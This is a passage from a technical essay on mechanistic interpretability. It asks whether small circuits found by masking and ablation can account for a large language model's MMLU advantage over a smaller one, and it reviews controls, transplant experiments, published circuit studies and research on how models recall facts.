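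A circuit that does well on the search questions but scores at chance on new ones may have memorized the answers, or the large model's knowledge may be scattered. If the knowledge is scattered, the search keeps only the parts of the model that its own questions draw on, so the circuit fails on new questions even though the knowledge it contains is genuine. Rewording the search questions and reordering their options can separate these explanations. If the circuit still answers the reworded versions, it probably contains the facts, and its failure on new questions suggests that the knowledge is scattered. If it fails on the reworded versions too, the mask has fitted the original wording. For a circuit found on a single question, rewordings of that question are the only held-out test.

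Held-out questions don't rule out that the mask learned a general skill, because the masked random networks also got their scores on test images that the search had not used. Running the same search on an untrained model with the same architecture can check for this. Its best circuit should score at chance on held-out questions, since random weights contain no knowledge of chemistry. If it scores higher, the search has probably found a shortcut in the questions, such as the longest option tending to be correct, and part of the trained model's score may come from the same shortcut.

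A related control keeps the trained weights but gives every search question a random wrong answer. If the search finds a circuit for these answers that is about as small as the real one, then success on the search questions is only weak evidence that the real circuit carries the gap.

### Random circuits and a pruned small model

Comparing the circuit with random ones of the same size shows whether it matters which parts the mask keeps. Matching only the total number of components isn't enough, because MLP layers are much larger than heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* therefore draws its random sets from outside the circuit, with the same numbers of heads and MLP layers. If random circuits keep as much of the gap as the selected one, either the circuit is so large that almost any selection would work as well, or the reference prompts are supplying the answers.

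The small model needs the same search because pruning can raise a model's score, perhaps by removing components that push towards wrong answers. The circuits from the John and Mary task and the Python task that outperformed the models they came from are examples. Comparing a pruned large model with an unpruned small one therefore credits the large model's circuit with gains that pruning would have given either model.

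These accuracies are invented:

| Comparison | Lower end | Circuit | Upper end | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models unpruned | 60% | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Best circuit of the small model as the lower end | 66% | 72% | 75% | 67% |
| Best circuit of each model, whatever its size | 66% | 72% | 78% | 50% |

The bottom row is the fairest comparison, though the top row is still the gap share. The control matters most for the Gemma 3 pair, because the lettered format may be lowering the 1B model's score. If pruning raised that score to 45%, more than half of the gap would have come from the 1B model failing to express knowledge it already had.

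### Repeating the search

Different random seeds often produce different masks, which doesn't matter for the gap share as long as the masks' held-out scores agree. If the scores disagree, the experimenter should report the whole range, because choosing the seed with the best held-out score uses the held-out data to search for the circuit.

Changing the search method is a harder test for any claim about which components carry the advantage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits of heads and MLP layers found by two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits), the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected these circuits more than the choice of task did.

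### Removing the circuit, and testing it on other tasks

Removing the circuit and leaving the rest of the large model running tests necessity. In a gap experiment there is a natural target for the result:

```
share of the gap lost = (large - large without the circuit) / (large - small)
```

Suppose the large model scores 75% and the small one 60%. If removing the circuit lowers the large model's score to 61%, the model has lost 93% of its lead and kept the abilities it shares with the small model, which is the desired result. If the score falls to 25%, the loss is 333% of the lead, and the circuit evidently includes machinery that both models need, such as the parts that process the question. If the score falls only to 73%, either other parts can do the same job, perhaps through self-repair, or the intact model doesn't rely on this circuit.

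A drop on the chosen questions is hard to interpret without other tasks for comparison. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* makes this comparison on six tasks, using five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters. The tasks are addition, Boolean logic, the John and Mary sentences, the color questions, and both halves of ARC. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers kept the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit was made up of the units kept for at least half of its examples. They set this circuit to zero and scored the model on 200 held-out examples, then repeated this with the other five tasks' circuits.

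| | Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP layers, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that the task's circuit covers (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit and not another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components were consistent from one example to the next, and on most tasks removing them did more damage than removing random sets. But with EAP-IG, removing the circuit for addition or Boolean logic hurt an unrelated task about as much as removing that task's own circuit did. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred across the examples of a task. Removing the neuron circuit for the John and Mary task, however, left the model's accuracy on that task unchanged. The components that appeared only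 in the circuit for addition were specific to it, and removing them took away 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

The component circuits probably have poor specificity because they share MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers, half of the model's total. Repeating the experiments with mean ablation led to the same conclusions. The study tested only removal, so these circuits might still differ in what they can do alone.

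For the Qwen3 pair, a circuit of whole components would probably also contain many general-purpose MLP layers. Removing it would hurt performance on almost every task, so we could learn nothing about the source of the lead from the large drop on hard MMLU questions. The best comparison tasks are those where the small and large models score about the same. Removing a circuit that carries only the advantage should barely change the large model's scores on these tasks.

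### Circuits that people can read

A circuit may seem unlikely to be an artifact of the search if researchers can follow what each part of it does. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from OpenAI, has the most readable circuits so far. The researchers trained models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 tasks, they then trained masks to find the smallest circuit that reached a set loss. Each task had two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string.

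On average, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges (nonzero weights) as circuits in an ordinary dense model with the same loss on its training text. The circuit for closing strings needs 9 edges. Removing the circuits from the full models severely damaged performance, so the circuits passed a test of necessity as well as sufficiency.

Circuit size evidently depends on the model's training as well as the task, so a large circuit in Qwen3-8B would not prove that the knowledge has to be spread out. But the sparse models are very inefficient to train, and the researchers have struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. None of the tasks involves the kind of knowledge that MMLU tests.

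The paper's best evidence is a correct prediction about the unpruned model. One circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If the unpruned model works this way, a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The researchers found such mistakes in both the unpruned model and dense models of similar ability. A mask that only fitted the search examples would be unlikely to yield a correct prediction.

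A readable circuit can still misrepresent the model it comes from. A 2026 replication with models trained on simple stories confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, although the advantage was weaker on one of its three tasks. It also found several signs that the circuits did not match what the full models do.

One test was a version of the wrong-answer control. The normal task was to continue a sentence about a man with "he" and one about a woman with "she". The altered task used "is" for a man and "when" for a woman, which makes no sense, but the search still found a circuit with more than 95% accuracy. That circuit had about 30 nodes (neurons or similarly small units), compared with about 10 for the sensible task. The larger size is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still tiny.

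Another sign came from sentences with two names, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. The names had opposite genders in every search example, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Of 100 searches with different seeds, 77 reached a low loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender, while the full model gave it 81% on average. Testing on more held-out sentences with opposite-gender names would not have exposed this. For MMLU, an experimenter could replace the answer letters with numbers, or ask for the answer in words, and check whether the circuit handles the change as well as the large model does.

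Part of the explanation is a rescaling step that transformers apply to the residual stream. When a search sets most of the model to zero, the stream shrinks, and the rescaling amplifies what is left. A few components can then produce an output that normally takes many. Holding the rescaling at the full model's values made the circuits much larger. Resample ablation should be less vulnerable to this problem, because the inserted activations keep the stream at roughly its normal size.

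A search may also select components whose errors happen to cancel when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Ablating random portions of the rest of the model can reveal this. If a circuit keeps 80% of the gap when all of the rest is ablated but only 30% when half of it is, the circuit probably depends on that cancellation.

The replication is only limited evidence against OpenAI's circuits. It used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits, while OpenAI used mean ablation, which the replication's researcher later suspected would have been more faithful. Correct answers are also harder to fake on knowledge questions than on pronouns, because rearranging a few heads cannot supply a fact such as fluorine being the most electronegative element. If a circuit answers many new questions of this kind and the reference prompts don't supply the answers, the facts must be in the parts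 it kept, even if it retrieves them in an unusual way.

### Moving the part into the small model

In the 2023 dialogue, Shlegeris originally suggested adding the large model's mechanism to the small model, which would be the most convincing positive test. The small model already handles grammar and the question format, so the test requires no ablation and avoids arguments about which reference prompts are fair. The gap share is then the small model's gain divided by the gap.

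Moving an attention head from the large model into the small one is difficult because the models' internal signals don't match. In Llama 2, the 7B model has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, while the 13B model has 40 layers and a residual stream of 5,120. A head from the 13B model would therefore receive an input that is too short. Even if the lengths matched, the same position in the two vectors would mean different things, because each model develops its own arrangement during training. The head therefore needs one translation for its input and another for its output. Translations trained on the test's subject matter may add knowledge that didn't come from the head.

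Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Incompatibility*, tried to move parameters between the chat versions of these two models. Their own method ranks the 13B model's neurons by importance for a task, selects as many as the 7B model has room for, and converts them to the right size with a small translation network. It then adds the result to the 7B model's parameters. They also tested an existing method that uses the 13B parameters as a starting point for further training on 1,000 examples. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Neural Incompatibility*, later trained the 7B model to imitate the 13B model's outputs and the translated outputs of its layers.

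| Change to the 7B model | MMLU | Gap share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.20 | 0% |
| 13B parameters added without learned translation | 38.50 | −66% |
| 13B parameters added after translation | 44.40 | 2% |
| Training that starts from 13B parameters | 49.60 | 62% |
| The same training from random values | 49.73 | 64% |
| The same training from the 7B model's own parameters | 49.77 | 64% |
| Training to imitate the 13B model | 50.30 | 70% |
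| The full 13B model, for comparison | 52.90 | 100% |

The next two rows from Tan and colleagues show that the 62% is not evidence of a successful transplant. Starting from random values worked just as well, so the training closed the gap and the 13B parameters contributed nothing measurable on MMLU. A thousand examples can't teach a model 57 subjects, so much of this gap probably came from how the 7B chat model handled the test. The transplanted parameters helped with some other tasks, such as programming, but starting from the 7B model's own parameters always helped more.

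The 70% that Gu and colleagues report is also hard to attribute to a transplant. Their method is close to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, but they don't report plain distillation for comparison. They ran their method once, and it beat training from random starting values by only 0.57 points.

Another approach is model stitching, which runs the early layers of one model, translates the residual stream, and finishes in the late layers of another. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025), the translation is a linear map plus a constant. These are losses on web text:

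| Pair | Small | Large | Small, then large | Large, then small | Large, with its stream translated to the small model's format and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

No combination of the two models beat the small model alone, even though each contained a large portion of the bigger one. The last column helps explain why. GPT-2 medium kept about 87% of its lead after its stream had passed through the narrower format, so most of the useful information fits, but the late layers of GPT-2 small apparently can't use it. For the Gemma pair, the round trip alone made predictions worse by more than the whole gap, so the translation is a serious problem there too. Chen and colleagues trained the maps to reproduce activations.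 Training them to predict text would probably have given better scores. They also moved whole blocks of layers, while a circuit would need many smaller connections at different depths.

A small model can improve after a transplant without gaining a new ability. In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how the activations of Qwen1.5-14B change when a prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. They mapped the average change into the activation space of Qwen1.5-7B and added it at every layer. The 7B model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 8.0% to 20.1%. But a change taken from a 4B model also raised a 14B model's accuracy on another mathematics test, from 61.1% to 71.3%. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the method brings out abilities the receiving model already has. A transplant experiment should therefore use questions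 that the small model still fails after some training on their format.

By the late layers, the large model's residual stream already contains the answer, so copying those activations into the small model while both read the same question could transfer little more than the answer itself, such as the letter C. Moving the parameters avoids this, because the transplanted part then has to compute the answer from the small model's own activations. The experimenter should train the translations between the two models on ordinary text and repeat the procedure with a random part of the same size.

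Moving an explanation of the circuit into the small model, instead of the circuit itself, would partly avoid the mismatch in widths. The explanation of the bracket circuit is a short rule that a programmer could write as code and connect to another model. For MMLU, the explanation might consist mostly of facts. Anyone can add facts to a small model's prompt without knowing the circuit, so a gain from adding them would not be evidence about the circuit.

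### From results to claims

All of these results assume a small circuit that reaches a gap share of 80% on the questions used in the search.

| Further results | Strongest claim they support |
|---|---|
| It guesses on held-out questions and on reworded search questions | A mask fitted these questions |
| It answers reworded search questions but guesses on held-out ones | The circuit contains what these particular questions need |
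| It reaches 80% on held-out questions, but a circuit from an untrained model scores as well | The questions have a shortcut that a mask can learn |
| It reaches 80% on held-out questions, but random circuits of the same size do too | The choice of parts doesn't matter |
| It reaches 80% on held-out questions, but the pruned small model scores as well | Pruning closes the gap without the large model |
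| It passes all the tests above, but removing it barely hurts the large model | This circuit is sufficient for most of the gap, and the large model can manage without it |
| It passes all the tests above, but removing it ruins unrelated tasks as well | This circuit is sufficient for most of the gap, but it includes general-purpose machinery |
| It passes all the tests above, and removing it lowers the large model to about the small model's score while sparing other tasks | This circuit carries most of the gap |
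| In addition, moving it into the small model closes most of the gap, and moving a random part does not | This circuit carries most of the gap, and its mechanism works outside the large model |

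## Circuits found on multiple-choice knowledge questions

Two experiments on MMLU come closest to the proposed test. Wu and Barez searched for a separate circuit for each question, while Tsui and colleagues searched for circuits that work for a whole subject. Both teams ablated most of a model and measured what the rest could still do. Because they compared the result only with the same model, intact or ablated, their scores are versions of faithfulness and don't measure how much of a large model's advantage over a small one the circuit carries.

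### A circuit for each question

Wu and Barez used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 1,595 questions from nine MMLU subjects, including astronomy, nutrition and international law. They drew these subjects at random from 52 in which a much stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored at least 95%. This selection does not favor questions that large models answer better than small ones, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with about a billion parameters, would normally be the small model in such a comparison.

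They ablated edges using replacement activations from a prompt with the same four options, but with the question replaced by "Which is the most possible answer?" The complement therefore still processes the options and the format, and the circuit has to supply whatever depends on the question. This test is stricter than one using the relettered reference prompts in *MIB*, which Wu and Barez say mostly lead to circuits for matching letters. It is less strict than Nanda's version with unrelated prompts, because a model can sometimes guess the answer from the options alone.

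Three marketing questions show how much the options can reveal about the correct answer. The first three columns of numbers are the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The circuits come from the attribution method EAP-IG.

| Question and circuit size | Full model | Full model without the question | Circuit | Faithfulness | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
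| 1, with 5,000 edges | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2, with 250,000 edges | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3, with 5,000 edges | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 3, the model strongly prefers the correct option even when it can't see the question. On question 2, it does better without the question than with it. Ordinary faithfulness gives strange results in such cases, because it divides by the difference between the first two columns, which can be small or negative. Wu and Barez therefore introduced Normalized Deviation Faithfulness, or NDF:

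```
NDF = 1 - min( |full - circuit| / |full - full without the question| , 1 )
```

A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model exactly. It scores 0 if its output differs from the full model's, in either direction, by at least as much as the full model's output changes when the question is removed. The main experiments use the same formula with logits instead of probabilities.

NDF measures how closely a circuit matches the full model, not whether it answers correctly. On question 1, the full model scores the wrong options slightly higher than the right one, while the circuit scores the right one higher, so the circuit gets an NDF of 0. A circuit that perfectly reproduced one of the model's mistakes would get 1. Gap share would rank the circuit that answers correctly above the one that reproduces the mistake.

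### The best of ten circuits

Attribution scores are noisy for a single question, and small errors change which edges make it into the circuit. Wu and Barez deal with this by making several attempts, a method they call best-of-N sampling:

1. GPT-4o writes nine rewordings of the question.
2. EAP-IG ranks the model's edges on the original question and on each rewording.
3. The top 5,000 edges of each ranking form a circuit, which gives ten circuits.
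4. The experimenter runs all ten on the original question and keeps the one with the highest NDF.

The winning circuits had an average NDF of about 0.6 on MMLU, with 1.3% of the model's edges. Circuits built from only the original question's ranking needed 200,000 edges, about half of the model's total, to reach the same score. Using that ranking alone would therefore have overstated the circuit size these questions need by a factor of 40. Averaging the ten rankings into one didn't help, perhaps because it ranks edges lower if only the original wording needs them.

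Wu and Barez also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on multiplication and on MMLU's astronomy questions. They report circuits of 5,000 edges, 0.3% of the total, with an average NDF of 0.4. Circuits chosen by the ordinary ranking did not reach that score even with 300,000 edges.

Random circuits score between 0.1 and 0.2 on average, because NDF can't go below zero and the worst circuits therefore can't offset those that do well by chance. This means the score of 0.6 is only about halfway from a random circuit to a perfect one.

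The search also chooses each circuit using the same question and score that it then reports. Picking one of ten circuits takes 3.3 bits of information, and 2 bits are enough to specify a letter from A to D, so the choice alone could in principle supply the answer. Wu and Barez ran a control on the astronomy questions. The best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so picking the best of ten can't explain most of the result.

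This control doesn't rule out that some of the 5,000 edges simply push towards C whenever the answer to that question is C, since the attribution method ranks edges by how much they favor the correct letter over the others. Testing the winning circuit on an eleventh wording, with the options in a new order, would show whether it does more than that. The John and Mary task in GPT-2 small provides some evidence of a real mechanism. Wu and Barez took one sentence and five variants of it, found a 500-edge circuit for each, and compared these six circuits with a shared circuit found from 1,000 sentences. All seven had 66 edges in common.

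They also removed the circuits and ran the rest of the model, which scored about as badly as a random circuit. The same thing happened when they removed circuits found by the weaker search methods, even though those circuits couldn't reproduce the model's answer on their own. It is evidently much easier to break the model by removing a few thousand highly ranked edges than to find edges that are enough to reproduce its answer.

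The result supports a circuit that is small only in its number of connections. This model has 528 heads and MLP layers, so 5,000 edges could give each one more than nine connections, and the circuit could include nearly all of the model's parameters. Each question also gets its own circuit, so the result doesn't settle Nanda's worry about scattered knowledge, which mainly concerns circuits shared across questions.

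### A circuit for each subject

Tsui and colleagues tested shared circuits in Qwen3-1.7B. They treated each attention head and each MLP layer as one unit, for a total of 476. They used ten MMLU subjects in which the full model almost always ranked the correct letter above one particular wrong letter. For each subject, they used 12 questions to search for a circuit and held out 24 others.

Every component outside the circuit received its activation from another question in the same subject. This is the resample ablation that Nanda proposed, except that the reference prompts share the target's subject, so the components outside the circuit still supply the subject as well as the format. A circuit passed if the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's was at most 20% of the divergence when every component was ablated.

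The search trains a small neural network to propose circuits. The network starts from the whole model, adds or removes one component at a time, and determines when to stop. The only feedback is whether the resulting circuit passes. To find several circuits per subject, training rewards a passing circuit only for what the other passing circuits in its batch don't already cover, so a circuit that adds spare components to another passing circuit gets no reward.

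For each subject, the network found about nine circuits that passed but would fail if they lost any single component. In the three subjects whose circuits Tsui and colleagues show in detail, the median sizes were 49, 55 and 67 components, or 10 to 14% of the total. Circuits for the same subject differed a lot. For one subject, 14 circuits used 189 components among them, and only 7 of those appeared in all 14.

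On the questions used in the search, the circuits kept 74% of the full model's accuracy. Circuits found by a version of ACDC that removes whole components instead of edges kept the same share. Circuits made of components selected by attribution or by the size of their weights kept only about 20%, no better than circuits of randomly chosen components.

The circuits did much worse on held-out questions. Tsui and colleagues score closeness to the full model's predictions on a scale where ablating everything gives 0 and the full model gives 1. A circuit needed 0.8 to pass during the search, but the circuits averaged 0.38 on held-out questions. ACDC did slightly better, at 0.42, although its circuits could be any size, while most other methods had to produce circuits of a fixed size. Accuracy on the held-out questions was 21%, against 64% for the full model and 25% for guessing.

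### Why the circuits did worse than guessing

Tsui and colleagues blame the low accuracy on the heavy ablation, since random circuits also tended to choose a plausible wrong option. A more specific cause may be the choice of reference questions. Their comparisons used the reference question's correct letter as the wrong letter, so it presumably always differed from the target's correct letter. The complement would then always push towards a wrong answer, as in the sports example from Miller and colleagues.

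The numbers fit this explanation well. A fully ablated model answers the reference question instead of the target question. It gets the reference question right 64% of the time, and that answer is always wrong for the target. If the other 36% of its answers are spread evenly over the remaining three letters, it picks the target's letter 12% of the time, close to the 13% that the random circuits scored. With 12% as the floor, an accuracy of 21% is about a sixth of the way up to the full model's. But the circuits beat a plain attribution ranking by only 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

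The gap share would be negative for any smaller model that did at least as well as guessing. For a model that guesses, it would be (21 − 25) / (64 − 25), or −10%, and for a better small model it would be even lower.

This failure is the closest published result to a test of Nanda's proposal with shared circuits, but it is weak evidence against such circuits in general because the search used only 12 questions. Choosing 55 of 476 components takes about 240 bits, ten times the number needed to store the answers to 12 four-option questions. Rewording the questions would help show whether the masks merely fitted them, and searching with several hundred questions would be a fairer test.

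Another of their experiments suggests that the circuits depend on the ablation. They took circuits that had passed the test and switched randomly chosen components back on, which brings the model closer to the intact one. A circuit that carried the answer robustly should still pass after this change. In Qwen3-1.7B, 83% of the larger circuits failed, and adding more components tended to make the failures worse. In Qwen3-8B, 56% failed, mostly by a narrow margin.

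Tsui and colleagues also searched Qwen3-8B for circuits for 24 simpler tasks that are not multiple-choice, such as naming a country's capital, giving the symbol of a chemical element or adding two numbers. For each task they combined all the circuits they found. The three combinations they show in detail contain 36 to 81 of the model's 1,188 components. With all other components ablated, the combined circuits ranked the right answer above a wrong one on an average of 86% of their own task's prompts and 8% of prompts from unrelated kinds of task.

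One kind of fact may therefore need only a few components, even in the 8B model. But most tasks had just ten prompts, used for both the search and the test. The search also found no circuit for any of the grammar tasks, which are presumably no harder for the model than chemistry, so a failed search is weak evidence that no small circuit exists.

### Naming the letter in Chinchilla

To answer an MMLU question, a model has to work out which option is correct and then produce that option's letter. A large model could be ahead in either step. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how the letter is produced in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They first scored three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU in two ways, by the letter the model chose and by which option's text it found most likely:

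| Model | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model did no better than chance when scored on the letter of the answer, but somewhat better when scored on its text, so it had some knowledge it couldn't express as a letter. Lieberum and colleagues confirmed this with questions that need no knowledge, such as picking which of four options is the word fragment "concent". Only the 70B model did better than chance. The smaller models had learned to answer with one of the four letters, but spread their probability evenly across all four.

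Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, rather than because the skill is hard to learn. Results from newer models support this. Qwen3-0.6B scores 52.81% on MMLU when answering by letter, with less than a tenth of the parameters of the Chinchilla model that scored 26%.

The researchers looked for the components that produce the answer letter by measuring how much each one directly adds to the correct letter's logit, relative to the average for the four letters. They used six MMLU subjects on which Chinchilla does especially well. Chinchilla has 5,200 heads and MLP layers, and 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. The researchers then ran the model on one question and inserted the activations that these 45 components had on a second question. This recovered most of the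 model's usual accuracy and loss on the second question.

The inserted activations came from a run of the whole model, so the rest of the model had already computed the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that less than 1% of the components carry most of Chinchilla's performance on MMLU. Lieberum and colleagues describe what they found as a cross-section of the circuit. Nanda's test would require the 45 components to compute their outputs while everything feeding into them was ablated, and they would almost certainly fail.

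The study does give a fairly detailed account of how the letter is produced, although the researchers did not verify every step:

1. Some heads move information from the text of the correct option to the last position in the prompt. The most important of these is in layer 24 of 80, so the model has apparently identified the right option fairly early.
2. The "correct letter" heads use this information to find the label in front of that option, and copy its letter to the output. The strongest is in layer 40.
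3. Later heads seem to amplify the result.

Other components among the 45 work less systematically. Some heads attend mostly to the same letter whatever the answer is, and most of the MLP layers strongly support only one or two of the four letters.

The researchers then investigated what the correct letter heads respond to. A head chooses where to attend by comparing a vector from its current position with vectors from earlier positions. The researchers could reduce these vectors to three dimensions in the correct letter heads without hurting performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that the three dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second item". If so, the reduced heads should work equally well with other labels. With random capital letters in place of A to D, the reduced heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did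 badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The explanation is therefore partly right, but the heads also depend on the particular letters A, B, C and D.

### How much of the gap comes from naming the letter

When the Chinchilla models are scored by letter, the 70B model leads the 7B model by 42 points. If the 7B model could name letters perfectly, its score would rise to perhaps 32%, which is what it gets when scored by text. That would close 14% of the gap. But if the 70B model could not name letters, it would fall to about 25% and lose its whole lead. The same skill therefore accounts for 14% or about 100% of the gap, depending on which model we change. These figures are rough because scoring by text isn't a pure measure of knowledge either, and the 70B model does slightly worse by text than by letter.

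The order matters because a model needs both skills to answer a question, so their effects multiply. Suppose a large model knows the answer to 70% of the questions and names the letter correctly 98% of the time, while a small model knows 45% and names the letter correctly 40% of the time. Whenever either step fails, the model guesses and is right a quarter of the time:

```
accuracy = 25% + 75% × (share known) × (share named correctly)
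```

| | Names the letter 40% of the time | Names the letter 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Knows 45% of the answers | 38.5% (small model) | 58.1% |
| Knows 70% of the answers | 46.0% | 76.5% (large model) |

The large model's accuracy is 38 points higher than the small model's. Improving only the small model's letter-naming raises its accuracy by 19.6 points, improving only its knowledge raises it by 7.5, and improving both adds 10.9 points beyond the sum of those gains. This split is clearer than a single percentage for letter-naming, which would be 52% of the gap if letter-naming is improved first and 80% (30.5 points) if it is improved after knowledge, with neither order being the right one.

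This also affects what a circuit experiment can show. Imagine a circuit that contains everything the large model uses to name letters and none of its knowledge. These are the results we would expect from different tests of it:

| Test | Accuracy | Gap share |
|---|---|---|
| Move the circuit into the small model | 58.1% | 52% |
| Ablate the rest of the large model, with unrelated questions as reference prompts | 25% | −36% |
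| Ablate the rest of the large model, with the same question and reordered options as the reference prompt | About 76% | About 100% |

With unrelated reference prompts, the circuit has no answer to name. With reordered options, the complement supplies one.

An experimenter can avoid most of this by choosing two models that both name letters well, and checking that they do with questions like the one about "concent". If, as a guess, Qwen3-8B always names the letter correctly and Qwen3-1.7B does 98% of the time, then by the same formula letter-naming would account for 5% of their gap on MMLU if improved first and 7% if improved last, so the order would hardly matter. The check is more important for the Gemma 3 pair, because the 1B model's score of 26.26 is similar to that of the 7B Chinchilla model.

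A small circuit could plausibly carry the part of the gap between two models that comes from naming the right option's letter, since a few heads seem to do most of the letter-naming in Chinchilla. But Lieberum and colleagues chose not to study how the model finds the right option, and that step probably accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two Qwen3 models.

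## How widely factual knowledge is spread through a model

A model usually has to recall facts to find the right option, so the size of a circuit for hard questions depends on how the model stores those facts. Nanda's main worry was that this knowledge is spread across many MLP layers.

### How a model recalls one fact

Researchers mostly study recall with short prompts that name a subject and a relation and leave the model to supply the answer. GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing to find where such answers come from:

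1. Run the model normally and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that it loses much of its confidence in the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activation at one token and one layer.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring a single residual stream vector, at layer 15 of 48 and at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's name.

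Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the rest of the route in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J:

1. Early MLP layers add information about the subject to the residual stream at the last token of its name. For "Joe Montana", the vector comes to favor words such as "quarterback", "NFL" and "Award".
2. Attention carries the relation, such as "plays the sport of", to the last position in the prompt.
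3. Later attention heads use the relation to pick out the matching attribute at the subject's position and copy it to the last position.

They checked the first step by converting the vector at the subject's last token into its 50 highest-scoring words. In the upper layers, close to half of these were words that Wikipedia uses in passages about the subject. The share was 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's raw embeddings. They checked the later steps by blocking attention from the last position. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words had its largest effect in earlier layers, lowering the probability by 35 to 45%.

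Attention heads carried out the extraction in about 70% of the predictions, and many of them stored subject-attribute pairs in their parameters, so some factual knowledge sits outside the MLP layers. The extraction also seems to happen in only a few layers. Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, using optimal ablation instead of noise to hide the subject. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last position then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% with noise. For the layers around 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise.

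Recalling even a simple fact can depend on several separate contributions. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads raise the scores of things connected with the Colosseum, whichever attribute is requested, while others raise the scores of countries in general. "Italy" gets the highest score because both kinds of head raise it. A circuit that leaves out some of these heads may still favor the right answer, but by a smaller margin, which resample ablation can easily reverse.

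The general picture seems to hold in newer models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the causal tracing on Gemma-2-2B and found the strongest sign of MLP involvement in layers 3 to 10. Those are eight of the model's 26 layers, so the result narrows the search only moderately. Like the experiment on Chinchilla's 45 components, causal tracing restores activations that the whole model has already computed, so it locates the information but doesn't measure how many parameters are needed to produce it.

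### Looking for facts in individual neurons

In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, tried to work out how MLP layers look up a fact. The project, *Fact Finding*, used the sports task mentioned earlier, in which Pythia 2.8B names the sport that an athlete plays. The team chose this model because it was the smallest that could do the task well for many athletes. They kept 1,500 athletes for whom it gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, then simplified the model step by step:

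| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| A simple linear readout in place of everything from layer 16 on | 98% |
| Further simplifications, including no attention from layer 2 on | Up to 94% |
| The same, with the readout directly after layer 6 | 85% |

The team built the readout from the weights of a single attention head and the unembedding, so the readout could not have learned the athletes' sports. In the last row, the first two layers combine the parts of the name, and MLP layers 2 to 6 look up the sport.

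This result is more relevant to Nanda's proposal than the team's aims suggest. Those five MLP layers have about 262 million parameters, or 9% of the model. The embedding and the parts needed from the first two layers bring the total to roughly 500 million, or 18%. Guessing among three sports gives about 33% accuracy, so 85% is 78% of the way from guessing to the full model. If a smaller Pythia model could only guess, the circuit would account for 78% of the larger model's advantage, just short of Nanda's threshold. The circuit would have about a third as many parameters as Pythia 1.4B.

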